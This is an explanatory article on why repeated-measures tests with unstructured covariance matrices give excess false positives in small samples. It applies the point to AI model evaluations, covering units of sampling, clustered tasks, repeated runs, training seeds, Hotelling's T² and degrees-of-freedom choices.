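# False positives in small repeated-measures comparisons: unstructured covariance models, the Kenward-Roger correction, and significance tests in AI evaluation

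## The test and the terms needed to follow it

A repeated-measures comparison measures the same units under several conditions and tests whether the average score differs between conditions. The units might be patients a clinic examines at six visits, or programming tasks that four AI models each attempt. A healthier patient or an easier task shifts the scores in all conditions alike, so the study needs fewer units than it would if each condition used different ones. Researchers often rely on this to run small studies. Oberfeld and Franke (2012), in *Evaluating the robustness of repeated measures analyses*, give 3 to 30 people as the typical sample in the parts of experimental psychology and neuroscience they studied, where training a participant or running a scanner is expensive.

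A common analysis for repeated measurements is a multilevel model that estimates every variance and covariance freely. With few units, its tests can produce false positives far more often than the stated 5% of the time. Statisticians have proposed corrections, including the Kenward-Roger correction. Comparisons of AI models on a handful of long, costly tasks also produce small repeated-measures datasets.

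### The score table

The data form a table with n rows, one for each unit, and m columns, one for each condition. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) uses a sleep-deprivation study with this layout. Eighteen people took reaction-time tests on ten days, the first after normal sleep and the rest while restricted to three hours of sleep a night. The table has 18 rows and 10 columns, and each cell holds one person's average reaction time on one day.

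The results of an AI evaluation can be arranged in the same kind of table. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses the recorded answers of six language models to the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering 14 subjects. Each row is a question instead of a person, and each column is a model instead of a day, so n is 1,497 and m is 6. In other comparisons, each row is a training seed (the random starting point of one training run) and the columns are the training methods being compared.

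The 18 people matter only as a sample. Each condition has a mean μ over the whole population from which the units come, and the column averages in the table miss those means by some amount of luck. The null hypothesis is that the population means are all equal:

μ₁ = μ₂ = … = μₘ

An omnibus test is a single test of whether all m condition means are equal. It has m − 1 numerator degrees of freedom, because m means are equal exactly when m − 1 differences between them are zero. A contrast is a weighted sum of condition means whose weights add up to zero, and its test has one numerator degree of freedom. Model A minus model B is a contrast, and so is the average of two new models minus the old one.

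### Error rates

Either kind of test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, the analyst reports a difference when p is below 0.05. If no difference exists and the test is exact, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Haverkamp and Beauducel (2017) point out in *Violation of the Sphericity Assumption and Its Effect on Type-I Error Rates*, so 5% of them fall below 0.05 by chance. This 5% is the nominal rate. The Type I error rate is the share of tests that actually report a difference when none exists, and it exceeds the nominal rate whenever the calculation understates how much the results vary by chance.

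Testing many contrasts also makes a false positive more likely, even in large samples. Mandujano Reyes simulated 2,000 evaluations of four equally good models on 400 questions and tested all six pairs each time. At least one pair gave a false positive in 19.2% of the evaluations, compared with 5.2% for the omnibus test. Each pairwise test was sound enough on its own, but running six of them gave each evaluation six chances of a false positive.

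Statisticians also use simulation to check a single test. They generate thousands of tables in which the true means are equal, run the test on each, and count how often p falls below 0.05. Bradley complained in *Robustness?* (1978) that the field had no standard quantitative definition of how far from 5% is too far. Most later work adopted Bradley's liberal criterion, which accepts a test if its true error rate is between half and one and a half times the nominal rate, or between 2.5% and 7.5% for a 5% test. This range is generous, since a test with a true rate of 7.4% passes even though it produces nearly 50% more false positives than it should. Simulation noise is small by comparison, because with 5,000 simulated tables the estimated rate of an exact test will usually fall between 4.4% and 5.6%.

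### The covariance matrix

How much a difference between two column averages varies by luck depends on how the columns move together. The covariance matrix of the conditions records this. Suppose three AI models, A, B and C, have the following matrix over the population of tasks:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| **B** | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| **C** | 40 | 40 | 100 |

The diagonal holds the variances. A variance of 100 means a model's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. The other cells hold the covariances, which are positive when two models tend to do well on the same tasks. A and B might be two versions of one system that score low on the same tasks, while C comes from a different developer.

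The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. For A minus B, that is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40, and for A minus C it is 120. Dividing this variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the two averages. With 20 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 points for A minus B and 2.4 points for A minus C.

Statistical models differ in what they assume about this matrix. Compound symmetry means one common variance and one common covariance. Sphericity is looser and requires only that the differences between all pairs of conditions have the same variance. An unstructured covariance has no such restriction. The matrix above satisfies neither compound symmetry nor sphericity, and it forms the last row here:

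| Pattern | Variances of A, B, C | Covariances AB, AC, BC | Variances of A − B, A − C, B − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound symmetry | 100, 100, 100 | 60, 60, 60 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Sphericity only | 100, 120, 140 | 70, 80, 90 | 80, 80, 80 |
| Neither | 100, 100, 100 | 80, 40, 40 | 40, 120, 120 |

Data like the middle row are a rarity in practice, and Haverkamp and Beauducel left them out of their simulations for that reason.

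An analyst who wrongly assumed compound symmetry for the last row would in effect average the three covariances and get a standard error of about 2.2 points for every pair. The analyst would then miss real differences between A and B, the two versions, because that standard error is too large for their comparison, and would find too many false positives in the comparisons with C, where it is too small.

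Assuming an unstructured covariance matrix is safer than assuming compound symmetry, but it requires estimating more parameters. Compound symmetry has 2 parameters however many conditions there are. With m conditions, an unstructured matrix has m variances and m(m − 1)/2 covariances, for a total of m(m + 1)/2 parameters. The total is 6 for three conditions, 45 for nine and 78 for twelve.

### The model and its test

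The usual tool for such tables is the linear mixed model. For the row of scores yᵢ that belongs to unit i, *Mixed Models for Repeated Measures*, a guide that accompanies the R package mmrm, gives the standard form:

yᵢ = Xᵢβ + Zᵢbᵢ + εᵢ

The fixed effects β are the same for every unit. In a plain score table they are the m condition means, which the analyst wants to know. The random effects bᵢ are unit i's departures from those means, which the model treats as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The matrices Xᵢ and Zᵢ record which effects apply to which score, and εᵢ is the remaining noise. A model with both fixed and random effects is called a "mixed" model.

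The simplest random effect is a random intercept, a single number per unit that is added to every score in its row. If these numbers have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², every score has variance τ² + σ² and any two scores in a row have covariance τ². This is compound symmetry, so an analyst who enters "task" as a random intercept has assumed it. To fit an unstructured covariance instead, the analyst can drop the random effects and let the noise within a row have any covariance matrix. The result is still called a mixed model, although it no longer has random effects.

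Social scientists and education researchers tend to call these models "multilevel" or "hierarchical", because they picture measurement occasions as one level of data and individuals as a second level that contains them. Clinical trial statisticians call them "mixed models for repeated measures", or MMRM. For a plain score table, models under any of these names give the same test if they use the same covariance assumption, estimation method and small-sample settings.

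Fitting the model takes three steps. Generalised least squares estimates the fixed effects, giving noisy scores less weight and allowing for the overlap between correlated ones:

β̂ = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹X′V⁻¹y

Here y stacks all the scores into one column, and V is their covariance matrix, with one copy of the m × m matrix for each unit. In a complete table, β̂ is the column averages, whatever V is. V still determines the standard errors, because the covariance matrix of β̂ is (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹. As SAS's *The HPLMIXED Procedure* notes, the method requires V, which is unknown. The software therefore has to use an estimate, V̂.

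That estimate usually comes from restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. Ordinary maximum likelihood makes the variances too small, since, as Tang (2016), in *Closed-form REML estimators and sample size determination for mixed effects models*, explains, it ignores the degrees of freedom that go into estimating the means. REML removes the fixed effects from the likelihood by integrating over them, and then picks the V that maximises

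−½ log|V| − ½ log|X′V⁻¹X| − ½ r′V⁻¹r

where r stands for the residuals y − Xβ̂. The middle term is what ordinary maximum likelihood lacks. In a complete table with an unstructured covariance the difference is a familiar one: REML divides the sums of squares and products by n − 1, and maximum likelihood divides them by n. With ten units, maximum likelihood comes out 10% too low on average.

The last step is the Wald test, which divides an estimated effect by its estimated standard error. For several contrasts at once, stacked as the rows of a matrix L, the statistic is

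W = (Lβ̂)′ [L(X′V̂⁻¹X)⁻¹L′]⁻¹ (Lβ̂)

When L has one row, W is the square of the estimate divided by its standard error, and when L has m − 1 independent rows, W gives the omnibus test. The large-sample test compares W with a chi-squared distribution, treating V̂ as the true V. Halekoh and Højsgaard warn in *A Kenward-Roger Approximation and Parametric Bootstrap Methods for Tests* that chi-squared tests of this type can be very poor in small and moderate samples. The unadjusted F statistic is W divided by the number of contrasts. The Kenward-Roger correction adjusts this statistic, the standard errors and the degrees of freedom to allow for the uncertainty in V̂.

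Two older tests are useful for comparison. For a complete table with an unstructured covariance, the omnibus W is Hotelling's T², the multi-condition version of the paired t statistic. Its exact distribution is known for normal data, but the test requires at least as many units as conditions. Repeated measures ANOVA divides the variation between condition averages by the residual variation and compares the ratio with an F distribution on m − 1 and (n − 1)(m − 1) degrees of freedom. With two conditions, this F is the square of the paired t statistic. For normal data, the ANOVA test is exact under sphericity, and the Greenhouse-Geisser and Huynh-Feldt corrections reduce its degrees of freedom when sphericity fails. On the six language models, Mandujano Reyes obtained F = 4.45 on 5 and 7,480 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.0005.

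The choice of analysis can change a p-value even in a fairly large sample. Haverkamp and Beauducel compared the average answers of 90 men across nine questionnaire items. On the same data, repeated measures ANOVA gave p = 0.120 and the model with an unstructured covariance gave p = 0.095.

### Why analysts choose an unstructured covariance, and its cost

The main advantage of an unstructured matrix is that it makes no assumption about the covariances that could be violated. This matters most in clinical trials, because the protocol generally fixes the primary analysis in advance. Tang calls it difficult, if not impossible, to specify the right covariance structure at that stage, and adds that regulators may not accept a stronger assumption without rigid justification. Waiting for the data does not help much in a small study either. *Modeling the Mean with Time as a Categorical Variable in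 Longitudinal Designs* (Zahrieh, Wang and Le-Rademacher, 2026) says that no reliable method exists for picking the best structure from a small sample, and advises using an unstructured matrix wherever the data allow one.

The other reason to use a mixed model is that it can handle missing scores. Repeated measures ANOVA needs complete rows, whereas a mixed model uses whatever scores each unit has. If a patient attends visits 1, 3 and 4 out of five, the software described in mmrm's *Model Fitting Algorithm* uses the matching three rows and columns of the covariance matrix. The results are valid if the scores are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a score being missing may depend on the observed scores but not on the missing ones. An AI evaluation that drops a task whenever a model was about to fail it would break this condition. Any mixed model can handle missing scores this way,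 but Zahrieh and colleagues point out that this validity is lost if the covariance structure is wrong, which is a further argument for using an unstructured matrix.

An unstructured matrix requires many estimates from few units. One of the trials that Zahrieh and colleagues re-examined followed 14 adults with an inherited bone disorder and measured a blood marker five times after treatment began. An unstructured matrix for five occasions has 15 parameters, one more than the number of patients. The trial's protocol specified compound symmetry, but Zahrieh and colleagues fitted both structures and found that the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters, strongly favoured the unstructured one. Compound symmetry was therefore probably wrong, although there was very little data for estimating the unstructured matrix.

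The imbalance worsens quickly as conditions are added. *Differences of Type I error rates for ANOVA and Multilevel-Linear-Models* (Haverkamp and Beauducel, 2019) simulated studies with as few as 15 people, each measured on 12 occasions. From those 180 scores, the software must estimate 12 means and 78 variances and covariances. An uncorrected Wald test treats the 78 estimates as if they were the true values, which raises the false positive rate above 5% in samples this small.

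## Deciding what the sample is in an AI evaluation

In a study of 15 people, n is 15, but in an AI evaluation n can be counted in several ways. CASE-Bench, which Yu, Fan and colleagues introduced in *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), is a benchmark that tests models on rewriting code that once contained a security hole. It has 145 tasks from 51 software projects. Six models attempted each task three times under each of 19 methods for choosing which other code to show them, for a total of 49,590 attempts. n could be the number of attempts, tasks or projects. Yu and colleagues based their confidence intervals on the 51 projects because just six projects supplied 67 of the tasks.

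The right choice depends on the claim, since each unit allows for a different source of luck:

| What n counts | Claim the test supports |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on fixed tasks | Model A scores higher than model B on these tasks |
| Questions or tasks | Model A scores higher on tasks like these |
| Groups of tasks, such as repositories | Model A scores higher on tasks from other repositories like these |
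| Training seeds | Training method A produces higher-scoring models than method B on these tasks |

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions ("benchmark accuracy") and its performance across the wider set of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of the latter must also allow for chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

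A claim about only the questions tested is sometimes enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving theory test whose questions are public and of important open problems, where the goal is to solve the problem itself. Most evaluations are meant to estimate an ability, so the claim is about tasks similar to those tested.

How far results generalise beyond a benchmark's tasks depends on how its builders chose them. Yu and colleagues started from 1,236 records of known vulnerabilities, dropped every fix that touched more than ten files, and later rejected cases where the old code no longer built or the exploit did not work. Their results generalise at most to vulnerabilities that would pass the same filters. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, larger item pools and tighter confidence intervals improve only the estimate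 of performance on the benchmark's own kind of item, and provide no evidence about other task formats or real deployment.

### Questions as a sample

The usual starting point for these calculations is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at the AI company Anthropic. Miller treats the n questions of an evaluation as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of questions. The score on question i then has two parts:

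sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the model's expected score on that question and εᵢ is the luck of one particular answer. To compare models A and B on the same questions, the analyst takes the difference dᵢ on each question and computes

SE(A − B) = √( Σᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

where d̄ is the average difference. This is the standard error in an ordinary paired t test. For a 95% confidence interval, Miller adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which relies on a normal approximation that can fail for small sets of pass/fail scores.

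Pairing helps because models tend to score poorly on the same questions. If each model would get the same score every time it answered a given question, and the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their mean scores. For the six language models on MMLU-Pro, Mandujano Reyes obtained F = 4.45 with repeated measures ANOVA, while an ANOVA that ignored which question each score came from gave F = 2.90.

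Miller also gives a formula for how many questions an evaluation needs. For a 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, it comes to

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²/k) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the expected difference across questions, σ² is the variance of the difference from one set of answers to the next, and k is the number of answers per question from each model. With ω² = 1/9, no luck in the answers and a true difference of 3 percentage points, n is 969. Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but by the paper's own variance formula that correlation gives 1/12, which lowers n to 727. Either figure is far beyond most benchmarks of long agent tasks.

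### Groups of related tasks

The paired formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently. In many benchmarks, though, questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one repository. If model A is better suited to a repository, its scores rise on all the tasks from that repository, and the effective number of observations is smaller than the number of tasks.

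Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. The analyst adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each group j to get a group total Tⱼ, and then computes

SE(A − B) = (1/n) √( Σⱼ Tⱼ² )

If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they largely cancel when summed, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. The totals are large if the deviations all have the same sign, and each group then counts as roughly one observation.

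The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary 0.44. The clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 times on the RACE-H reading test. These ratios are for a single model's score and may be smaller for a difference between models, because pairing already removes the part of a group's difficulty that both models share.

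Grouping matters a great deal for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software issues for testing coding agents. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that 46% of the issues come from one project, the web framework Django. A common measure of concentration, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives the number of equally large groups that would be just as concentrated. Here it can be no more than about 4.7, however many other repositories there are. An analyst can still use n = 500 for a claim only about issues from these particular repositories, but has far fewer independent pieces of evidence for a claim about coding in general.

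### Repeated runs of the same model

Language models give different answers when asked the same question again, so evaluators often run each task several times. Wang splits the variance of a difference between two models accordingly:

total variance = variance of the expected difference across questions + average variance across answers to one question

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second part prediction noise. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise.

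Wang measured data noise and prediction noise for many model pairs and found that prediction noise is typically larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise. In a SWE-bench Verified comparison of two training runs that began from the same saved model, the ratio was about one sixth. Averaging each question's score over five successive stages of training raised the z-score of that comparison from 1.7 to 3.5. The relative size of the two kinds of noise also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On the coding test CRUXEval, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

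Wang calculates the accuracy difference needed to reach p < 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two typical models with about 50% accuracy. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem requires a difference of 11 percentage points. Pairing the models' results by problem or averaging over several answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

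These figures make repeated runs look like a cheap substitute for more tasks, but only up to a limit. Suppose two models attempt 12 long tasks. The expected difference between them varies across tasks with a variance of 100, and the difference on any one task varies across runs with a variance of 400. With k runs of each model per task, the standard error of the average difference is

√( (100 + 400/k) / 12 )

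For the narrower claim about these 12 tasks only, the 100 drops out:

| Runs per task (k) | Standard error for "tasks like these" | Standard error for "these tasks" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Adding runs cannot bring the middle column below 2.9. If model A leads by 5 points after ten runs, the lead is 2.7 standard errors for the claim about these tasks but only 1.5 for the claim about tasks like these. We could safely say that A did better on this benchmark, but not that it is better at this kind of work.

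More tasks would help with both. A study with 120 tasks and one run each would make as many runs as a study with 12 tasks and ten runs each, but its standard error for tasks like these would be 2.0 points instead of 3.4. By Miller's formula, detecting a true lead of 5 points takes 157 tasks with one run each or 44 tasks with ten runs each. It takes at least 32 tasks no matter how many times each task is run.

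Treating the 120 differences from 12 tasks and ten runs as 120 independent units is a serious mistake. The calculated standard error would be about 2.0 points instead of the true 3.4, and the test would give a false positive in roughly 24% of evaluations where the models are equally good over the whole population of tasks. Averaging the runs for each task and testing the 12 average differences avoids the problem. The analyst does not need to know the two variances, 100 and 400, separately, because the variance of the 12 averages estimates 100 + 400/k. The test has 11 degrees of freedom for any k.

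Separating the two parts requires repeated runs, because we cannot tell from a single run how much of the variation is luck. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models the noise in benchmarks with automated judges, uses three runs per item for this reason.

### What studies of repeated runs can claim

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of a configuration's pass rate across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points. Using the median of 1.5 points, they calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. The sample size in this calculation is the number of runs, so the result applies to improvements on these 500 tasks.

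The choice of tasks in the benchmark adds random error to the variation between runs. One of the configurations had an average pass rate of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The binomial formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run on 500 tasks, so the choice of tasks must contribute about another 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the error from variation between runs to about 0.5 points but would not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Pairing results by task would remove some of that error from a comparison between two agents.

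Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used a single task. They had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The programs' accuracy on flights the agents had not seen varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six pairings. In comparisons based on three runs of each pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The study precisely estimates the variation between runs on this task, but the sample size is 1 for any claim about other tasks. With a small change to the task, testing on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

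The value of repeated runs varies widely between benchmarks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran an agent five times on 50 computer-use tasks. The agent solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. Only about 7% of the variance in these scores comes from differences between runs, so unlimited repetition would shrink the standard error of the agent's score by less than 4%. In *AgentLens* (2026), by contrast, a mid-range model had mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user. Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate variation between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a model at temperature zero on 980 web development tasks, and 113 tasks passed in one run but failed in the other.

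### Training seeds and judges

When a researcher claims that a training method is better, the unit of sampling is the training run. Each run produces one model, and a different seed might have produced a better or worse one. Testing one model on thousands of questions measures that model precisely but doesn't show how much the method's results vary from run to run.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, correctly treated each training run as one observation when evaluating their own method for training classifiers to detect harmful requests and responses. Their test sets held 13,474 examples, but they used only the average score from each run, so n = 3 at each of three model sizes. The smallest model beat an earlier classifier, GuardReasoner, by 1.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.62). With three runs, the t test has two degrees of freedom, and an improvement must exceed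 4.3 standard errors to be significant, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. Each run of the largest model took 120 GPU-hours, which explains why studies with many runs are uncommon.

Liu and colleagues treated GuardReasoner's score as a fixed number, so their test supports the claim that their method beats the existing GuardReasoner model of each size. To show that it beats GuardReasoner's training method, they would have needed to train GuardReasoner with several seeds too. Seeds can be paired across methods only if runs with the same seed share something, such as the same starting weights or the same order of training data. Otherwise seed 1 of one method has no more in common with seed 1 of the other method than with its seed 2, and an unpaired test is appropriate.

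A test that uses questions as units can fail badly for claims about training methods. A training seed can shift a model's scores on many questions in the same direction, and this shift does not show up in the variation between questions. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than the nominal rate, and on another, HellaSwag, fewer did. On the first benchmark, a researcher with one seed per method would too often mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

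The same issue arises when a language model grades the answers. A judge may favour one system's style on every item, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that adding judges reduces this error but adding items does not. The analyst can instead limit the claim to a fixed panel of judges. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters of learners' writing, treating the three rating models as fixed raised a reliability coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is valid only for ratings by those three models, and the tutorial recommends that reports state whether their claims are limited in this way.

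### How large n is in current evaluations

Several current benchmarks have hundreds of tasks. *SWE-Replay* (2026) lists 731 public tasks for SWE-bench Pro, 500 for SWE-bench Verified, 300 for SWE-bench Multilingual and 50 for a reduced version of Verified. Benchmarks with longer tasks tend to be smaller. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite MLE-bench, with 75 machine learning competitions, and RE-Bench, with 7 research environments. *ORAgentBench* (2026) has 107 operations research tasks, but its results for each difficulty level are based on only 32, 41 or 34.

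Counting groups instead of tasks changes the picture for some benchmarks and hardly matters for others. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) took most of its tasks from different repositories. *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, used three benchmarks of broadly similar size, and two of them have only seven groups:

| Evaluation | Tasks or questions | Groups | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
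| MMLU-Pro subsample | 1,497 | 14 subjects | Mandujano Reyes |
| WatchPoint | 980 | 50 projects | *WatchPoint* |
| CASE-Bench | 145 | 51 projects | Yu and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Science | 119 | 98 repositories | *SWE-bench Science* |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 repositories | *MemTrace* |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 | 7 repository histories | *MemTrace* |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 7 projects | *MemTrace* |

For claims about the listed kinds of task, n is therefore often around 100 or more, and small-sample problems are mild if the number of models is modest. For claims that extend to new projects, n can be as low as 7, and for claims about training methods it is often 3. Samples of 3 or 7 are at or near the bottom of the range of 3 to 30 people that Oberfeld and Franke described in psychology and neuroscience.

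Benchmark builders can make groups less uneven in size when they select tasks. *RealSWE* (2026) selected 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and calculated an effective number of repositories, which falls when a few repositories dominate. The selected tasks still amounted to only 13.9 effective repositories, compared with 11.0 for the 848 tasks left out, 22.5% of which came from Django.

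### From the evaluation to the score table

Once the analyst has chosen the unit, the score table has one row for each. Each cell is an average over a task's runs if tasks are the units, or over all of a repository's tasks and their runs if repositories are. Using repositories as the units gives each one equal weight, so Django would count the same as the smallest project, and the average difference may change. When Yu and colleagues gave their projects equal weight, the gain from one of their methods fell from 5.5 to 4.9 points.

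Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, analysed the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as a table with 500 tasks as rows and 173 models as columns. Like an unstructured model, their method allows any covariance matrix within a row. Estimating that matrix would mean estimating 15,051 variances and covariances from 500 rows. Their method instead resamples whole rows at random and ranks the models again each time, which preserves the correlations without modelling them. It placed 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier, so even 500 tasks were too few to rank the best models reliably.

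Sphericity requires the differences between all pairs of models to have equal variances, and whether they roughly do depends on the number of runs. With one answer per question, Wang found that the standard error of the difference between two models with similar accuracy p is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, this is 2.2 points with 500 questions and 7.1 points with 50. Pairs at the same level of accuracy therefore usually have similar variances. Two results from a coding system called SWE-Fixer were exceptions on SWE-bench Verified, and Wang attributes this to the system using a deterministic filter instead of a fresh answer from the model.

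Prediction noise hides differences between pairs that averaging then exposes. Two versions of one system may have nearly the same expected score on every task, while a model from another developer has different strengths. Take the three models A, B and C from the earlier covariance matrix, where A and B are two versions of one system, and suppose the matrix describes their expected scores. Suppose also that each model's score on a task varies between runs with a variance of 200. Runs of different models are independent, so 400/k is added to the variance of every difference:

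| Runs per task (k) | Variance of A − B | Variance of A − C and B − C | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 520 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 80 | 160 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 120 | 3.0 |

Assuming equal variances would be nearly right with a single run. Ten runs make every comparison more precise, but the same assumption would then overstate the uncertainty of A minus B and understate that of the two comparisons with C.

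## Why an unstructured covariance produces false positives

The basic problem already appears with two conditions. The analyst takes the difference dᵢ on each unit and divides the average difference by its estimated standard error:

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences. In a complete table, this paired t statistic is also the Wald statistic of a model with an unstructured covariance. If s equalled the true standard deviation σ, the ratio would follow a normal distribution and would lie beyond ±1.96 in 5% of studies without a real difference. Because s is an estimate, the ratio instead follows a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which produces large values more often. An analyst who keeps the normal cutoff of 1.96 gets these error rates with normal data:

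| Units (n) | Correct cutoff | True error rate with a cutoff of 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 18.9% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12.2% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 8.2% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 6.0% |

The variance estimate s² is correct on average, but underestimates raise the false positive rate more than overestimates lower it. If s is half of σ, 1.96 estimated standard errors are only 0.98 true ones, and the chance of a false positive is 33%. If s is one and a half times σ, the chance is 0.3%. An overestimate can lower the rate by at most 5 percentage points, because the rate is 5% when s equals σ. With three units, s is less than half of σ in 22% of studies.

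The same table applies to comparisons of training methods over a few seeds. With three unpaired seeds per method, the pooled variance estimate has four degrees of freedom, the same as for five pairs, so the 1.96 cutoff gives a false positive in 12.2% of comparisons if the two variances are equal. With five seeds per method, the rate is 8.6%. Miller's intervals of 1.96 standard errors are fine for an evaluation with hundreds of independent questions, but not for a comparison with three seeds per method.

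Some software has encouraged this mistake. Stata's *Denominator degrees of freedom for mixed models* explains that before version 14, Stata's mixed models offered only tests based on the normal and chi-squared distributions. With two conditions, switching to the t cutoff solves the problem, giving a false positive rate of exactly 5% for normal data. With more conditions, replacing the normal cutoff with the obvious small-sample one is not enough.

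### From the t test to Hotelling's T²

Suppose five models attempt 12 tasks. Subtracting the fifth model's score from each of the others leaves four differences per task, and the omnibus null hypothesis is that all four have a population mean of zero. In general there are m − 1 differences per unit. If d̄ is the column of average differences and S is the sample covariance matrix of the differences, Hotelling's statistic is

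T² = n d̄′ S⁻¹ d̄

When there is only one difference, S is s² and T² is the square of the paired t statistic. T² is the same whichever model the analyst subtracts.

Penn State's *Inferences Regarding Multivariate Population Mean*, a set of course notes, gives the distribution of this statistic for normal data when the null hypothesis is true. If the true covariance matrix took the place of S, the statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are differences, here m − 1. With the estimated matrix, the exact result is

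T² × (n − m + 1) / ((n − 1)(m − 1)) ~ F(m − 1, n − m + 1)

where F(a, b) is the F distribution with a numerator and b denominator degrees of freedom, and "~" means "follows the distribution". Oberfeld and Franke checked the resulting test by simulation with 4, 8 and 16 conditions. For normal data its error rate was almost exactly 5% wherever there were enough units to run it.

Mixed-model software with an unstructured covariance also computes T², but it may compare the result with the wrong distribution. To test the unadjusted F statistic, here T²/(m − 1), the software must set the denominator degrees of freedom. According to SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure*, the default method for models of this kind splits the available degrees of freedom into between-unit and within-unit parts. A test of a difference between conditions would normally use the within-unit part, which is (n − 1)(m − 1) in a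 plain score table. For an unstructured matrix, SAS instead uses the between-unit part, n − 1, to improve the approximation in small samples.

With nine conditions and 20 units, this exception lowers the denominator degrees of freedom from 152 to 19. When no difference exists, using 152 would give a false positive in more than a third of studies, and using 19 gives one in 23.4%. With 19, the software reports a difference when the unadjusted F statistic exceeds 2.48. The exact test uses 12 degrees of freedom and multiplies F by 12/19, which raises the cutoff for the unadjusted F to 4.51.

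The general calculation takes one line. Let c be the 5% cutoff of F(m − 1, n − 1). The true error rate is the probability that a draw from F(m − 1, n − m + 1) exceeds

c × (n − m + 1) / (n − 1)

For m = 2 the factor is 1 and the two distributions coincide, so the rate is exactly 5%. For m = 3 the rate simplifies to 0.05^((n − 2)/(n − 1)), which is 5.9% with 20 units and 22.4% with three.

Ristl, Hothorn and colleagues (2019) explain in *Simultaneous inference for multiple marginal generalized estimating equation models* that an ordinary F cutoff accounts for the uncertainty in one estimated variance, while Hotelling's version accounts for that in a whole estimated covariance matrix. An analyst who uses n − 1 degrees of freedom with an unstructured matrix is therefore treating the matrix as if its only unknown were a single overall scale.

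Their own simulations covered a harder problem, with 40 or 100 subjects and repeated measurements of several outcomes, some of them counts or yes/no results. Without any small-sample adjustment, the Wald test for all outcomes together gave false positives in up to 41% of simulated studies, and the rate rose with the number of outcomes. Part of the excess came from a covariance estimator that tends to be too small in small samples. Correcting that bias but using the ordinary F cutoff still left the rate above 5% in some scenarios. Among the versions of this Wald test, only the one that combined the bias correction with Hotelling's scaling brought the rate down to 5% in every scenario.

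### Why inverting a noisy matrix exaggerates differences

REML divides by n − 1, so the estimated covariance matrix S is correct on average, but the test uses its inverse, S⁻¹, which is too large on average. Suppose two uncorrelated contrasts each have a true variance of 100, and a sample gives estimates of 50 and 150. The estimates average to the true value, but T² divides by them, and the average of 1/50 and 1/150 is 1/75 instead of 1/100. The statistic will be a third too large on average, and the excess comes from the contrast whose scores happened to vary little in this sample.

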